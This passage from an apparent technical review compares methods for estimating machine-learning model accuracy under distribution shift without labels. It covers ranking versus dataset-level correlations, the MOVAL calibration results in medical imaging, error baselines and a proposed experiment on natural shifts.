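### Ranking models or comparing datasets

A correlation across models on one dataset measures something different from a correlation across datasets for one model. Suppose the company has three text-to-SQL models and two new databases.

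| Model | Source accuracy (%) | Accuracy on database 1 (%) | Accuracy on database 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 30 |

Source accuracy ranks the models perfectly on each database, so it would score 1 on ODP-Bench's measure. But each model's source accuracy is the same for both databases, so it doesn't show that every model does 30 points worse on the second. A company could use it to choose between models, but not to decide where to release model A.

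Neither benchmark reports how well source accuracy alone would rank the models. This baseline matters because some methods already use source accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, ODP-Bench reports correlations of 0.99 for ATC and COTT, which set their thresholds using source accuracy, but 0.26 for the nuclear norm and 0.15 for the matrix norm, which don't use it. ATC may do well there largely because the models stay in roughly the same order as on the source data.

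A measure can also work well for one model but rank different models poorly. In Deng and colleagues' results, average energy had an $R^2$ of 0.80 with one model's accuracy across datasets, but a rank correlation of only 0.42 across models. Models produce logits on different scales, which matters only when comparing models.

Even a high correlation across models may not help find the best one. On one pair of backgrounds in the NICO++ dataset, ATC had a correlation of 0.95 over all the models but only 0.46 among the ten it ranked highest.

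A high correlation can arise by chance when few models are ranked. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models under three shifts between hospitals, with two ways of using source labels. Its highest correlation was 0.943, which means one neighbouring pair of models was in the wrong order. A random ranking would do at least that well about 0.8% of the time, and at least once in six independent attempts about 5% of the time. The result is promising for choosing a model, but it doesn't show how accurate that model will be at a new hospital.

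### Errors in percentage points

The estimates look better on natural shifts when errors are measured in percentage points. In the FRAP study, the negative-entropy version of ATC was off by 4.1 points on corrupted ImageNet images and 1.5 on natural shifts. COTT was off by 2.1 and 1.9. However, three of the four natural test sets were versions of ImageNet-V2, which was designed to be similar to ImageNet. A natural shift can be milder than an artificial one, so the lower errors may reflect the size of the shifts as much as their kind.

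*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) provides more varied evidence, from medicine. It presents MOVAL, which calibrates confidence separately for each predicted class. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier is right in 95% of the cases it calls harmless and 60% of those it calls cancer. A single ATC threshold can estimate the overall accuracy correctly but be wrong about the accuracy for each group. If a new clinic has more suspected cancers, the errors in the two estimates no longer cancel out. MOVAL instead sets one threshold per predicted class, and can also combine several kinds of confidence score.

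The tests used skin-lesion images from seven outside collections and two sets of corrupted photographs. Separate thresholds reduced ATC's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points. The combined version of MOVAL had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. Only the seven skin-lesion shifts, out of 197, were natural, but they carry a third of the weight because the results are averaged by task.

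MOVAL also improved performance estimates for models that outline organs and lesions in MRI scans. For brain lesions, the source data came from one scanner and the natural test data from 12 others. Across all the three-dimensional scans, natural and altered, the error in estimated F1 fell from 16.1 to 7.7 points.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues expect MOVAL to work best when a new scanner or site changes the images but the patients and labelling rules stay similar. When they tested it on only the two rarest classes of an unbalanced photograph collection, separate calibration reduced the error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large to be useful. They recommend checking a small labelled sample under severe shifts. A company's new database may well bring new users, subjects and business rules at once.

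### Guessing the average accuracy

An estimator with a low average error can still do worse than guessing. Suppose an estimator is off by 4 points on every dataset, and we test it on two groups of five datasets.

| | Similar datasets | Varied datasets |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracies (%) | 66, 68, 70, 72, 74 | 40, 55, 70, 85, 90 |
| Estimates (%) | 70, 72, 74, 68, 70 | 44, 51, 74, 81, 94 |
| Estimator's MAE | 4.0 | 4.0 |
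| MAE from guessing the average of the other four | 3.0 | 20.5 |

On the similar datasets, the company would do better to ignore the estimator. On the varied ones, the estimator removes about 80% of the error. A simple way to report this is

$$\text{gain} = 1 - \frac{\text{MAE of the estimator}}{\text{MAE of guessing the average}},$$

which is −0.33 for the first group and 0.80 for the second. To keep the comparison fair, the average must come from other datasets.

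ODP-Bench avoids this problem by using rank correlation, since a constant guess cannot rank anything. But rank correlation doesn't show how large the errors in estimated accuracy would be. The FusionSQL study reports errors in points but doesn't compare them with those of a constant guess.

### Evaluators trained on synthetic shifts

ODP-Bench doesn't test a plain distance between source and target embeddings. Its class-separation score uses embeddings, but only those of the target. It also excludes methods that require extra model training, and none of its ten methods is a trained evaluator like FusionSQL. Its finding about natural shifts therefore applies mainly to output scores.

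A raw distance would be at a disadvantage in ODP-Bench's ranking test, because different models' embeddings have different scales. A trained evaluator could be tested fairly, because it converts distances into estimated accuracies.

The FusionSQL results of Pham and colleagues are some evidence that training on synthetic shifts can work for natural ones. The shift from Spider to BIRD, for example, is natural in that different people collected the databases and wrote the questions. But one of the five targets, SynSQL-2.5M, is synthetic.

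For images, Pham and colleagues compare MetaEvaluator's training data with six established collections, including handwritten digits, house numbers and ordinary photographs. None of the six is among ODP-Bench's 29 shifted test sets. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results for FusionSQL or MetaEvaluator on ODP-Bench.

### A test on natural shifts

ODP-Bench's models are public, so researchers could run the missing comparison. They could train an evaluator for one iWildCam model, using only artificially altered source photographs, and use it to estimate the model's accuracy at each new camera location. Satellite images from different regions and years could provide further targets. Each location, region or year would count as one shift.

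The researchers should train two evaluators on the same altered photographs, one using embedding distances and the other using confidence scores. They should test whether each evaluator predicts accuracy better than both ATC and the average accuracy at the other locations. They should then repeat the training with natural shifts from other locations instead. If the distance evaluator failed after synthetic training but succeeded after natural training, the problem would be the training data. If it failed both times while the confidence evaluator succeeded, that would be evidence against the distances themselves. If neither evaluator could beat the average, the sceptics would have the better case, at least for this kind of shift.
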